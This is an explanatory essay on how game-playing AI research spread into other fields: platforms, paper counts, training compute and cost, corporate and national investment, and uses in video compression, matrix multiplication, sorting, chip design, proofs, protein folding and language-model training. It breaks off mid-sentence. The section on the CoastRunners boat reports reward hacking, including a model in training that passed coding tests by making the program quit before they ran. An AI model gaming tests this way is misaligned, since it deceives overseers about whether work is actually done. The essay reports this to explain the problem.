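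Ataraxos also looks ahead. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces to give the search a starting position. The program samples many of these predictions, plays out each possible move under them and averages the results. It then shifts its policy slightly towards the moves that did best and picks a move at random according to the new probabilities. In tests, this search raised its Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218. When the team ran the search without regard to the original policy, the rating fell to 1,733.

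| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips for two to three months | 16 graphics processors for a week, and 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Training games | 5.5 billion | 160 million |

DeepNash's training cost is approximate because one of its makers gave the length of training from memory. The two programs also never played each other, because DeepMind said that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Still, these uncertainties are far too small to explain the gap in cost. Faster software explains part of it, but Ataraxos also needed only about a thirtieth as many games. Ataraxos trained only on moves with an unusually large positive or negative advantage, which made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and the final player stronger.

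Another small team has had a similar success with Generals.io, an online strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These results make it unlikely that hidden information is what makes a game expensive to master, but they don't show that a university could now do the same for Dota 2. The $8,000 covers only the final training runs, not salaries or earlier experiments. Both teams also wrote their own very fast simulators, and Sokota and colleagues claim that their approach is practical only where such a simulator can be built. Ataraxos trained on 208 billion moves. Its simulator could produce that many in about six hours if it reached its makers' target of ten million a second.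 A single copy of Dota 2, running at the speed OpenAI used, would need more than 1,700 years to produce as many decisions.

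## How far the interest spread: platforms, papers, computing power and money

Few research groups could have run Dota 2 at OpenAI's scale, but from 2016 researchers had a growing choice of cheaper games. Companies were involved in most of the best-known platforms that followed the Atari environment, which a university group had built.

### Platforms after Atari

| Platform | Released | Builder | What it opened to outsiders |
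|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Gym | April 2016 | OpenAI | Atari games, simple control problems and simulated robots, all with one interface |
| ViZDoom | 2016 | Poznań University of Technology | The shooting game Doom, seen through the player's eyes |
| Project Malmo | July 2016 | Microsoft | Minecraft, a game of building and survival |
| DeepMind Lab | December 2016 | DeepMind | Three-dimensional mazes and puzzles |
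| Universe | December 2016 | OpenAI | Over a thousand games and web tasks, played with a virtual keyboard and mouse |
| StarCraft II environment | August 2017 | DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher | The full game, small practice tasks and recorded human games |
| NetHack Learning Environment | 2020 | Facebook and several universities | A dungeon game that generates new levels for every attempt |

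Gym was the most influential platform, mainly because it extended the Atari environment's common format to other kinds of task, so a researcher can move an agent from a maze to a simulated robot with few changes. *Games for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of such platforms, describes Gym and its multi-agent extension, PettingZoo, as the most used.

Some of the other platforms addressed weaknesses of the Atari benchmark. An Atari agent usually sees the whole playing area, but a ViZDoom agent sees only what is in front of it, so a monster can come up from behind. NetHack's levels change from game to game, so memorizing a route is useless. Universe was the most ambitious and the least successful, and OpenAI later dropped it in favour of a package of old console games.

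DQN's success on Atari is a more likely influence on this burst of activity than AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016. Microsoft announced its Minecraft project during the AlphaGo match, and Gym came out six weeks after it ended, so both teams must have started work before the match. DQN had already shown that one method could learn many games from the screen. But DQN depended on deep learning, which had already transformed image recognition, and people would probably have tried it on three-dimensional games even without DQN.

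Hu and colleagues list 40 single games for AI to play, 20 platforms that contain many games, and 26 environments in which AI designs games or parts of them. A few entries appear in more than one list. The survey covers 2016 to February 2024, and it starts in 2016 partly because Hu and colleagues see AlphaGo as a milestone. Without a comparable count for earlier years, these numbers can't show whether AlphaGo led to more platforms.

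The survey is better evidence of which games researchers could get access to. Only four of the 40 games are commercial titles with a public interface: StarCraft II, Dota 2, Honor of Kings and Dunk City Dynasty. Researchers generally can't see the source code of even these four, so they can't make a faster or simpler copy. Many groups wrote substitutes. microRTS keeps the basic mechanics of a strategy game and draws the units as coloured shapes. Pgx runs board games directly on the chips that train the agent, and its developers report 10 to 100 times the speed of other Python packages.

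The games were also less varied than one might expect from the totals. Hu and colleagues write that many of them share similar mechanisms and differ mostly in how they look.

The 26 design environments reflect a separate change within game research. Risi and Preuss trace it to talks in 2010 and 2012 by Alex Champandard and Youichiro Miyake, who wanted academics to work on problems that game companies had. A series of research meetings from 2012 also encouraged this change. Interest in generating levels and modelling players therefore started to grow before either DQN or AlphaGo.

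### Counting papers

Games took over much of the experimental work in reinforcement learning, where most publications came to rely on Atari. It is harder to tell whether interest in games spread to the rest of AI, because the whole field was growing so fast. The number of papers mentioning Go or StarCraft would have risen after 2016 even if games' share of research had stayed the same.

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) used 1.84 million papers from a large public archive to measure the growth of AI research. Of the AI papers they identified, 94% appeared after 2012 and 60% after 2018. In the first half of 2020, AI papers made up 20% of everything posted to the archive.

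They also asked whether AI research had become less varied. A program sorted the words in the papers' summaries into several hundred topics, and the researchers calculated diversity in three ways. One of these, the Rao-Stirling index, can be written as

$$D = \sum_{i \neq j} p_i\, p_j\, d_{ij}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of research on topic $i$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between topics $i$ and $j$, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.4. If each has half the research, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If one topic grows to 90%, the index falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.072. The index would also fall if the two topics appeared in the same papers more often.

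By this index, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 but stopped diversifying around 2017. A measure based only on how evenly papers were spread over topics gave nearly the same result. A third measure, which ignores how popular each topic is, levelled off at a different time.

Games probably didn't cause the change in 2017, though it came a year after the Lee match. The fastest-growing topics were in computer vision and language, where there was plenty of data for deep learning. Topics associated with older, logic-based AI declined. Klinger and colleagues didn't separate research on games from other work in this breakdown, so it doesn't show what share games had.

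Companies accounted for about 10% of participation in AI papers, ten times their share in other subjects, and their research was less diverse than everyone else's. They were also over-represented in papers on deep reinforcement learning, the method behind DQN and AlphaGo. The famous game results may have attracted companies to the method. But DeepMind is one of the most active companies in the data, so some of the over-representation may come from the laboratories that produced those results continuing their own work. By the researchers' rough estimates, the institutions with the least diverse research included universities (MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon) as well as Google and Microsoft.

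### Dominant benchmarks outside games

Atari's dominance in reinforcement learning looks less unusual when compared with other areas of AI research. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) counted the papers that used each dataset in language and vision research. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 22% in language had as many papers as the other 78%, so a dataset in the top group had, on average, about three and a half times as many papers as one outside it. With datasets of all ages included, the top 10% in language had as many papers as the other 90%, a ratio of nine to one per dataset. In vision, the top 5% had as many as the rest, a ratio of 19 to one.

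The complaint that researchers chase scores on a few shared tests is also older than the Atari benchmark. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) criticized a "hyper-focus" on standard datasets, especially a collection at the University of California, Irvine. It quotes Jaime Carbonell, the editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, who objected in 1992 that researchers measured accuracy on the Irvine data "without regard to performance on a larger external task". McCarthy said something similar about chess in 1997.

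Benchmarks influence what people work on. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, says they help set the goals of whole research communities. Researchers also came to follow benchmarks in work on photographs, text and small tables of numbers, so games can't be the main cause of this habit. Games may have strengthened it in reinforcement learning, where every task comes with a score.

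### Computing power

Researchers measure the computing power used to train a system, often called compute, by counting individual calculations, such as multiplications. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, did this for 123 notable systems built between 1952 and 2022. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, about as fast as chips improved. After that, it doubled about every six months, which amounts to more than a thousandfold increase over five years, compared with sevenfold at the old rate.

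In late 2015 a few systems began to use 10 to 100 times as much computation as others of their time. The first was the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Two years later AlphaGo Zero used far more, as the table shows. The figure for AlphaGo Zero is derived from a comparison by Alex Lyzhov, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, and the figure for OpenAI Five is converted from the 770 petaflop/s-days that OpenAI reported.

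| System | Year | Estimated training compute (calculations) | Compared with AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 2 × 10²³ | 1 |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | 7 × 10²², counting only updates to the weights | About a third |
| GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.5 times |
| Grok 4, a language model from xAI | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,500 times |

AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. The largest systems doubled their compute about every ten months. At that rate, GPT-3, which came out two and a half years later, would have used about nine times as much as AlphaGo Zero, but it used only one and a half times as much.

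Games can't have started the rapid growth in computing power used to train AI systems, which began around 2010, before DQN existed. Sevilla and colleagues connect that change to the spread of deep learning, with early successes in speech and image recognition. They also found that the computing power used to train ordinary systems kept growing at the same rate after 2016, so AlphaGo did not lead researchers in general to increase it faster.

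AlphaGo may still have shown other companies that a very large training run could be worth the expense, but the evidence for this is thin. Sevilla and colleagues picked out the exceptionally large systems by eye, then chose a numerical cut-off to match, and they acknowledge that the data allow other interpretations. If large systems would have grown anyway as companies got richer and chips got cheaper, AlphaGo was only the first of them.

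The computing power used by game-playing systems followed no clear trend. The estimated doubling time for 13 systems was 4.5 months, but the uncertainty was so large that computing power might have been shrinking. Estimates for vision and language, which had more systems, were much steadier. One possible explanation for the lack of a clear trend in games is that a poker program and a StarCraft program have little in common. Another is that nobody worked systematically to advance game-playing systems after each famous win, which fits with laboratories moving on to other work.

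### Who could afford it

Rough estimates put the cost of training at $35 million for AlphaGo Zero, $12 million for AlphaStar and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These can't be directly comparable, because AlphaGo Zero needed less computing than GPT-3, and the estimates therefore imply that each of its calculations cost about 11 times as much. Chips improved in between, but much of the gap probably comes from different assumptions about what DeepMind and OpenAI paid. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* spreads the cost of hardware over its working life and finds that the cost of the most expensive training run rose from under $1 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions of dollars today.

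No ordinary university could have paid the bill, whatever the exact amount. Risi and Preuss link most of the well-known successes in games to DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI, which had the computers and the staff. Programs that cost little to train, such as Ataraxos, came years later.

Sevilla and colleagues suggest that publicity may have justified the cost of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, whereas OpenAI could charge people to use GPT-3. Spending kept rising after the big matches ended largely because companies could keep selling language models, while they could win only so many famous matches.

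The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known. By May 2026, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about 50 times the number used to train AlphaGo Zero.

Not all of the newest models continue the climb in computing power. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, many far fewer, and that better algorithms had made up the difference. The only figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos is a guess of about 10²⁷ by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

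Even with a smaller final training run, the work is still expensive because a laboratory also needs computers for experiments, producing training data and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

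As Klinger and colleagues point out, companies had developed graphics processors to draw video games, and those chips turned out to be well suited to training neural networks. People who bought games for fun had therefore helped to pay for the hardware that made deep learning practical. This would have happened even if no AI researcher had worked on Atari or Go.

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

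Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a month after the first paper on DQN, DeepMind's program that taught itself to play Atari games. Press reports put the price at between $400 million and more than $600 million, although DeepMind had no product on sale. The obvious explanation is that DQN's results prompted the purchase.

Some evidence supports this. In an interview at the TED conference two months later, Google's chief executive, Larry Page, showed a video of the agent playing Atari and said how exciting it was. Large purchases also take time to negotiate, so Google could have seen the work well before the paper came out.

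But Google and Facebook already wanted deep learning researchers, and this demand did not depend on games. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students won ImageNet, a major image recognition contest, by a wide margin. They set up a company with no products, and Google bought it in March 2013. That December, Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, to run a new laboratory. Facebook had also reportedly tried to buy DeepMind.

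Google probably wanted a deep learning laboratory because of image recognition, and the Atari work helps to explain why it chose DeepMind. DeepMind had dozens of skilled researchers, and the Atari agent vividly demonstrated what they could do. Google might have bought a similar team with an equally good demonstration in robotics or speech, though perhaps for less money.

After Google bought DeepMind, the company trained AlphaGo Zero on Google's own chips, which an independent company of its size could hardly have afforded. The evidence that Google's money led to AlphaGo is stronger than the evidence that DeepMind's work on games led Google to buy it.

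Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, three months after OpenAI Five beat OG, and Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that it also gave OpenAI $500 million in cloud computing credits. The Dota 2 project had shown that OpenAI could run a huge training system for months. But in February 2019 OpenAI had also released GPT-2, a language model that attracted a great deal of attention. Either could have impressed an investor, and which mattered more can't be determined from the order of events.

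### South Korea after the Lee match

On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $860 million) on AI over five years. The plan included a new research institute backed by companies such as Samsung and Hyundai. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

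No other policy has such a direct link to a game. The match took place in Seoul, Lee was a national hero, and the president cited the match as a reason for the policy, so the timing was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

It is less clear how much extra money the match produced. Officials could not have worked out a five-year budget in two days, so they must have had some of the plan ready. *Nature* reported at the time that it wasn't clear whether the money was new or had already been set aside for AI. That week was a very good time for a government to draw attention to existing plans. The announcement is strong evidence that the match affected when and how South Korea presented its AI policy, but weak evidence that it added anything like 1 trillion won to research.

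### China's 2017 plan

In July 2017, China's State Council published a plan for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many writers have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957 and led it to spend more on science.

The best evidence for this comes from people close to the policy. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that two professors who had advised the Chinese government compared AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol to Sputnik. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who used to run Google's Chinese operation, made the comparison famous in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which applied it to the win over Ke Jie. Go comes from China and has great prestige there, so officials plausibly paid more attention to AlphaGo than they would have to a similar win at chess.

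The match against Ke in May 2017 came too late to have prompted the plan, though. It ended less than two months before the plan was published, and the science minister, Wan Gang, had already said in March that officials were drafting a national AI plan. Censors also kept the match off live television and websites in China, which seems at odds with the idea that it was supposed to rouse the nation.

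The match against Lee in March 2016 fits the dates much better, but China had begun promoting AI before that too. In July 2015 the State Council listed AI among the priorities of "Internet Plus", its programme for bringing the internet into other industries. A three-year AI plan followed in May 2016, only two months after the match, so officials had probably begun work on it earlier.

China had reasons besides Go to act on AI. The White House published two reports on AI in October 2016, including a national research strategy, and Chinese planners paid close attention to American policy. Chinese companies such as Baidu were already investing heavily in deep learning for speech and images. Canada, which had no Go match to prompt it, announced a national AI strategy in March 2017 to build on the work of deep learning researchers such as Hinton, who taught in Toronto.

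The advisers' account still deserves some weight, since they had seen the discussions and most commentators hadn't. It suggests that AlphaGo made senior officials take AI more seriously, which could have brought the plan forward or made it more ambitious. But the word of two professors a year after the match isn't enough to show that China would have had no plan without AlphaGo, and the 2015 programme suggests that China would have had one anyway.

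## What methods and ideas left games for other work

Work on games could help with other problems in four ways. A trained system could do a new job with its existing network. An algorithm could learn a new job from scratch. An engineering practice, such as running training on thousands of machines, could serve another project. An idea could lead people to build something using quite different methods.

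Trained game-playing systems have rarely been used for other work. AlphaGo's network accepts only Go positions as input, and an agent that had mastered Breakout failed after a slight change to the paddle. Researchers publish the algorithms they build and the changes they make to them, so algorithms are the easiest to trace from games to other work. Ideas are the hardest to trace because most have more than one source.

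### MuZero in video compression and data centres

MuZero, the DeepMind program that learns its own model of a game, had its first commercial use at YouTube. For each frame of a video, the compression software chooses a number from 0 to 255 that sets how heavily to compress that frame. As in Go, each choice affects what is possible later. If the software uses too much data on a person talking, it has too little left for the football match that follows.

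Video compression aims for the best picture within a size limit, with no opponent and no winner. Some videos are much harder to fit than others. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) tried a standard method that subtracts a penalty for exceeding the limit, but no single penalty suited every video. They then had the program compete against its own past results. It gets +1 for beating its running average on a video and −1 for doing worse, and staying within the limit takes priority over quality. Suppose its past attempts at a clip stayed within the limit and averaged 38.0 for quality. A new attempt that scores 38.2 within the limit earns +1, while one that scores 39 but exceeds the limit earns −1.

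MuZero compressed 3,062 five-second video clips into files that were on average 6.28% smaller than the standard software's at the same quality. Google DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4% on part of YouTube's live traffic. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, described the work to Fortune (2022) as "one tiny step into the real world".

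Researchers have also used MuZero to choose which data a chip should keep in its fastest memory. Dean puts the gain at about 4%, but that figure is for MuZero combined with the rules Google already used. *Optimizing Memory Mapping Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that MuZero alone improved 33 of 60 programs and made the whole set only 0.59% faster on average.

In trials, AlphaZero reduced the share of underused hardware in Google's data centres by up to 19%, according to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023). But Google later adopted a short rule for data-centre scheduling written by AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system in which language models write and revise programs. AlphaEvolve's developers reported that the rule worked better than a deep reinforcement learning approach and was easier to understand and fix.

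### AlphaTensor: matrix multiplication as a one-player game

A matrix is a table of numbers, and neural networks spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices. The usual way to multiply two 2 by 2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven and some extra additions. This saves time on large matrices, because each can be split into four smaller matrices, which take much longer to multiply than to add.

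*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices into a game. If the entries of two 2×2 matrices, read row by row, are $a_1$ to $a_4$ and $b_1$ to $b_4$, and those of their product are $c_1$ to $c_4$, then $c_1 = a_1b_1 + a_2b_3$.

The game starts with a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for each combination of an $a$, a $b$ and a $c$. A cell contains 1 if the product of its $a$ and $b$ is a term in the sum for its $c$, and 0 otherwise. The cells for $(a_1, b_1, c_1)$ and $(a_2, b_3, c_1)$ therefore contain 1, as do six others. The player has to turn every cell into 0.

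In each move, the player chooses three lists of weights. The first list, $u$, combines the $a$s into one number, and the second, $v$, does the same for the $b$s. The third, $w$, determines how much of their product to add to each $c$. The move then changes every cell $T_{ijk}$ of the cube:

$$T_{ijk} \leftarrow T_{ijk} - u_i v_j w_k$$

Each move stands for one multiplication, and the player loses a point for each move. A game that ends with an empty cube gives a correct way to multiply any two matrices of that size, and the shortest such game gives the way with the fewest multiplications.

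The usual method clears one cell per move and needs eight moves, while Strassen's method needs seven. Strassen's method can begin by multiplying $a_1 + a_4$ by $b_1 + b_4$ and adding the result to $c_1$ and $c_4$, which changes eight cells. Two of them go from 1 to 0 and are cleared, but the other six go from 0 to −1, so the cube now has 12 cells to clear instead of eight. A player who looked only one move ahead would never choose this move, so the problem suits a program that searches and estimates the value of a position.

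Fawzi and colleagues' program, AlphaTensor, uses AlphaZero's combination of a neural network and tree search. AlphaZero needed substantial changes because most interesting matrix sizes allow more than $10^{12}$ moves, compared with a few hundred in Go. AlphaTensor's network therefore samples some of the moves, and the search considers only those. The team made five million practice problems with known solutions by working backwards from random moves. They also rewrote each problem in many equivalent forms, since solving any one of them solves the original.

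Multiplying two 4 by 4 matrices by applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way to do it with 47, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4 by 5 matrix times a 5 by 5 matrix from 80 to 76. It could also optimize for speed on a particular chip, though the results were less effective on other chips.

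AlphaTensor clearly applied a game-playing algorithm to other work, but other methods have improved on some of its results. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced its 96 multiplications for 5 by 5 matrices to 95 in the same 0-and-1 arithmetic, without machine learning. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a 48-multiplication method for 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers, which also works for matrices of real numbers. Dean sees no ideas inherited from AlphaGo in AlphaEvolve.

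### AlphaDev and sorting

Large sorting programs repeatedly call small routines that sort three, four or five items. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) turned writing these routines into another one-player game in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. Each move adds one processor instruction, and the reward depends on whether the routine sorts its test inputs correctly and on how short or fast it is.

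AlphaDev found a program that sorts three items with 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The human version computed the smallest of A, B and C, even though an earlier step had already ensured that B was no larger than C. AlphaDev's program computed only the smaller of A and B, which gives the same answer. A brute-force search then proved that no program for sorting three items could be shorter.

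AlphaDev's sorting routines went into a standard C++ library that millions of people use. The headline speed gain of 70% is the best result for lists of five items. For lists of more than 250,000 items, the gain was about 1.7%.

Mankowitz and colleagues also tested a rival method that makes random changes to a program and usually keeps the improvements. When it started from a nearly optimal program, it matched AlphaDev on the fixed-length routines and used less computing. AlphaDev did better when it started from nothing, or when the routine had to handle lists of different lengths. This comparison is better evidence for the game-derived method than the 70% figure is, because it shows where the method was needed.

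AlphaZero's basic algorithm worked on all these problems, but specialists had to design a new reward and a new way to represent the task for each one. Castro thinks it is still true that applying reinforcement learning takes "as much art as science", as Sutton and Barto wrote in their 1998 textbook.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

AlphaChip, Google's system for arranging the parts of a computer chip, places large blocks one at a time, and its reward depends on estimates of wire length and crowding. The 2021 *Nature* paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues describes a system that uses no tree search and is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the method behind OpenAI Five. Dean nevertheless includes AlphaChip among the specialized versions of AlphaGo's method. Google gave the system its AlphaGo-like name only in 2024.

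The team reported that in under six hours the system produced layouts as good as or better than those of human engineers. Google has used it in several generations of its AI chips. Google says that on the Trillium generation, the system placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2% shorter on average than in its engineers' layouts.

Other specialists disputed the claim that learning was responsible. Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego tested Google's public code in 2023 and found that simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, and commercial software usually did better. Kahng withdrew a commentary in *Nature* in which he had praised the original paper. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued that the paper left out details needed to reproduce its results and compared the system with weak alternatives.

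Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in 2024 that Kahng's team had not first trained the system on other chips, although learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. They also said that the team had used far less computing power and stopped training too early. *Nature* reviewed the original paper and kept it, with an addendum.

Google's objections are serious, because a system that learns from experience will do badly on a test that gives it none. But Google's chip designs are secret, so nobody outside the company can repeat the most important comparison. Google's continued use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the system is useful to its engineers, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning beats the best older methods.

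### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, again adapted AlphaZero. Their system, AlphaProof, searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The position is what remains to be proved, a move is one proof step, and each step subtracts a point. The search must also handle proofs that split into several parts, all of which must succeed.

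Every game of Go begins with an empty board, but mathematics has no single starting position. The AlphaProof team therefore used a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still train by proving or disproving them.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then took two to three days on each of the three it solved.

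AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's search method, developed for games, with language modelling. Before any reinforcement learning, its network learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. General language models from Google and OpenAI then reached gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. AlphaZero's search is therefore only one of the ways to reach this level of mathematics.

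### Whether AlphaFold came from games

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, would be the most valuable example if its methods or ideas came from games. It contributed to a Nobel Prize in 2024 for Demis Hassabis and John Jumper. In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton wrote that AlphaFold had applied the foundations laid in games. But in November, Dean wrote that, despite its name, AlphaFold did not seem to inherit its concepts from AlphaGo.

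In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) said that DeepMind's systems in essence learn a model and use it to guide a search, whether for a Go move or a molecule. The first version of AlphaFold, from 2018, fits this account better than the second. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes this version. A neural network predicted the distances between parts of a protein, and a second step adjusted the protein's shape until it matched those distances (*Before and after AlphaFold2*).

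The description fits at that level of generality, but it also fits much work that didn't draw on games. The second step used gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes that reduce an error. In the conference talk *AlphaFold*, Senior (2020) said that a more conventional method with simulated annealing also worked. Both methods differ from the tree search used in Go.

The second version of AlphaFold, which reached near-experimental accuracy in 2020, resembles AlphaGo even less. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) trained a network on known protein structures to output the position of each atom directly. They describe no reinforcement learning or tree search. They credit computer vision and language processing with inspiring much of the recent work in their field, and one of their training tasks, filling in hidden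 parts of protein sequences, follows a method for language models.

One step in AlphaFold's training resembles self-play. The team used a trained network to predict about 350,000 protein structures, kept the most confident predictions and trained a new network partly on those. Unlike in self-play, where the rules of the game determine who won, there was no outside check on whether these predictions were right. The team compares this step to a method from image recognition.

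AlphaFold's links to game research are stronger in its people and timing. Hassabis told Scientific American that the project began roughly the day after the team returned from the AlphaGo match in Seoul (*One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*). David Silver, who led AlphaGo, co-wrote both AlphaFold papers, and Oriol Vinyals of AlphaStar co-wrote the second. But Rothman (2023) reports in *Starting at Go*, a history of the project, that Hassabis considered Jumper, who had come from protein physics, critical to its success.

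Hassabis also told the BBC's *DeepMind co-founder* about Foldit, a game in which people fold proteins as puzzles. Its players found several important structures, which suggested to him that intuition could succeed at protein folding. Dean is right about the methods in the AlphaFold papers. Moufarek and Bolton's claim holds only if "foundations" means a skilled team, Google's computers and the confidence to try something hard.

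### From Dota 2 to a robotic hand

In 2018 OpenAI used the same algorithm and training code for OpenAI Five, its five-player Dota 2 system, and for Dactyl, a human-like robotic hand that learned to turn a block to a requested position. The algorithm was PPO, which its inventors had tested on simulated robots and Atari games before that Dota 2 project. The project mostly added engineering, namely software that could run training reliably on thousands of processors.

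Dactyl gathered about 100 years of simulated practice in roughly 50 hours. To prepare it for a real robot hand, OpenAI randomly varied the simulation's friction, weights and other properties. In half of its trials on the real hand, it reached at least 13 target positions in a row before dropping the block or getting stuck. A version trained without the random variation typically reached none. This technique, which mattered most to the result, came from earlier robotics research rather than from games.

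In 2019, a later version of OpenAI's robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while a conventional program worked out which turns to make. It succeeded 60% of the time on average, and 20% from the hardest starting positions. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, said progress was faster in areas with more data.

### The boat that went in circles

In December 2016, OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand that the aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there indefinitely. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

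Researchers call this a misspecified reward because the number the agent increases differs from what its designers want. The boat became a standard example partly because anyone can see the problem in a few seconds of video. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, started a public list of such cases, which includes the boat and many others from games and simulations.

Researchers also found outside games that a system can earn rewards without doing what its designers intended. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a program that was rewarded for steering a simulated bicycle towards a goal but not penalised for steering away, so it rode in circles. Games made such failures easy to find and harmless. Similar failures now occur in useful work. In 2025 OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to pass coding tests by making the program quit before the tests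 ran.

### Learning from human preferences

If a designer can't write down the right reward, an agent might learn it from people. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which behaviour was better. A neural network called the reward model learned to predict the answers, and the agent used those predictions as its reward.

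If the model gives two clips total rewards of $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

$$P = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the chance is about 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo's formula for chess ratings.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) reports tests of its method on seven Atari games and several simulated robots. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no hand-written reward, from about 900 human comparisons between short video clips, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The Atari results were mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, training on human feedback worked better than training on the real score, because people rewarded early progress towards overtaking other cars. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the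 short clips were confusing.

Starting in 2019, OpenAI applied the approach to language models. Long Ouyang and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) described InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI then adapted for ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a reward model learned from the rankings, and PPO trained the language model to produce answers with higher predicted rewards. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

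PPO is the strongest example of a method that researchers tried on games and that later became important elsewhere. But the 2017 experiments used simulated robots just as much as games, and the method doesn't depend on games. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed how to train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and many developers adopted their method instead of PPO.

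### Reasoning models and checkable answers

In 2024, laboratories began to train language models to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, that September. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published its method for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. During training, a program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether code passes its tests. The result serves as the reward, so, as in Go, no person has to judge each attempt.

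DeepSeek's model writes several answers to each question. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

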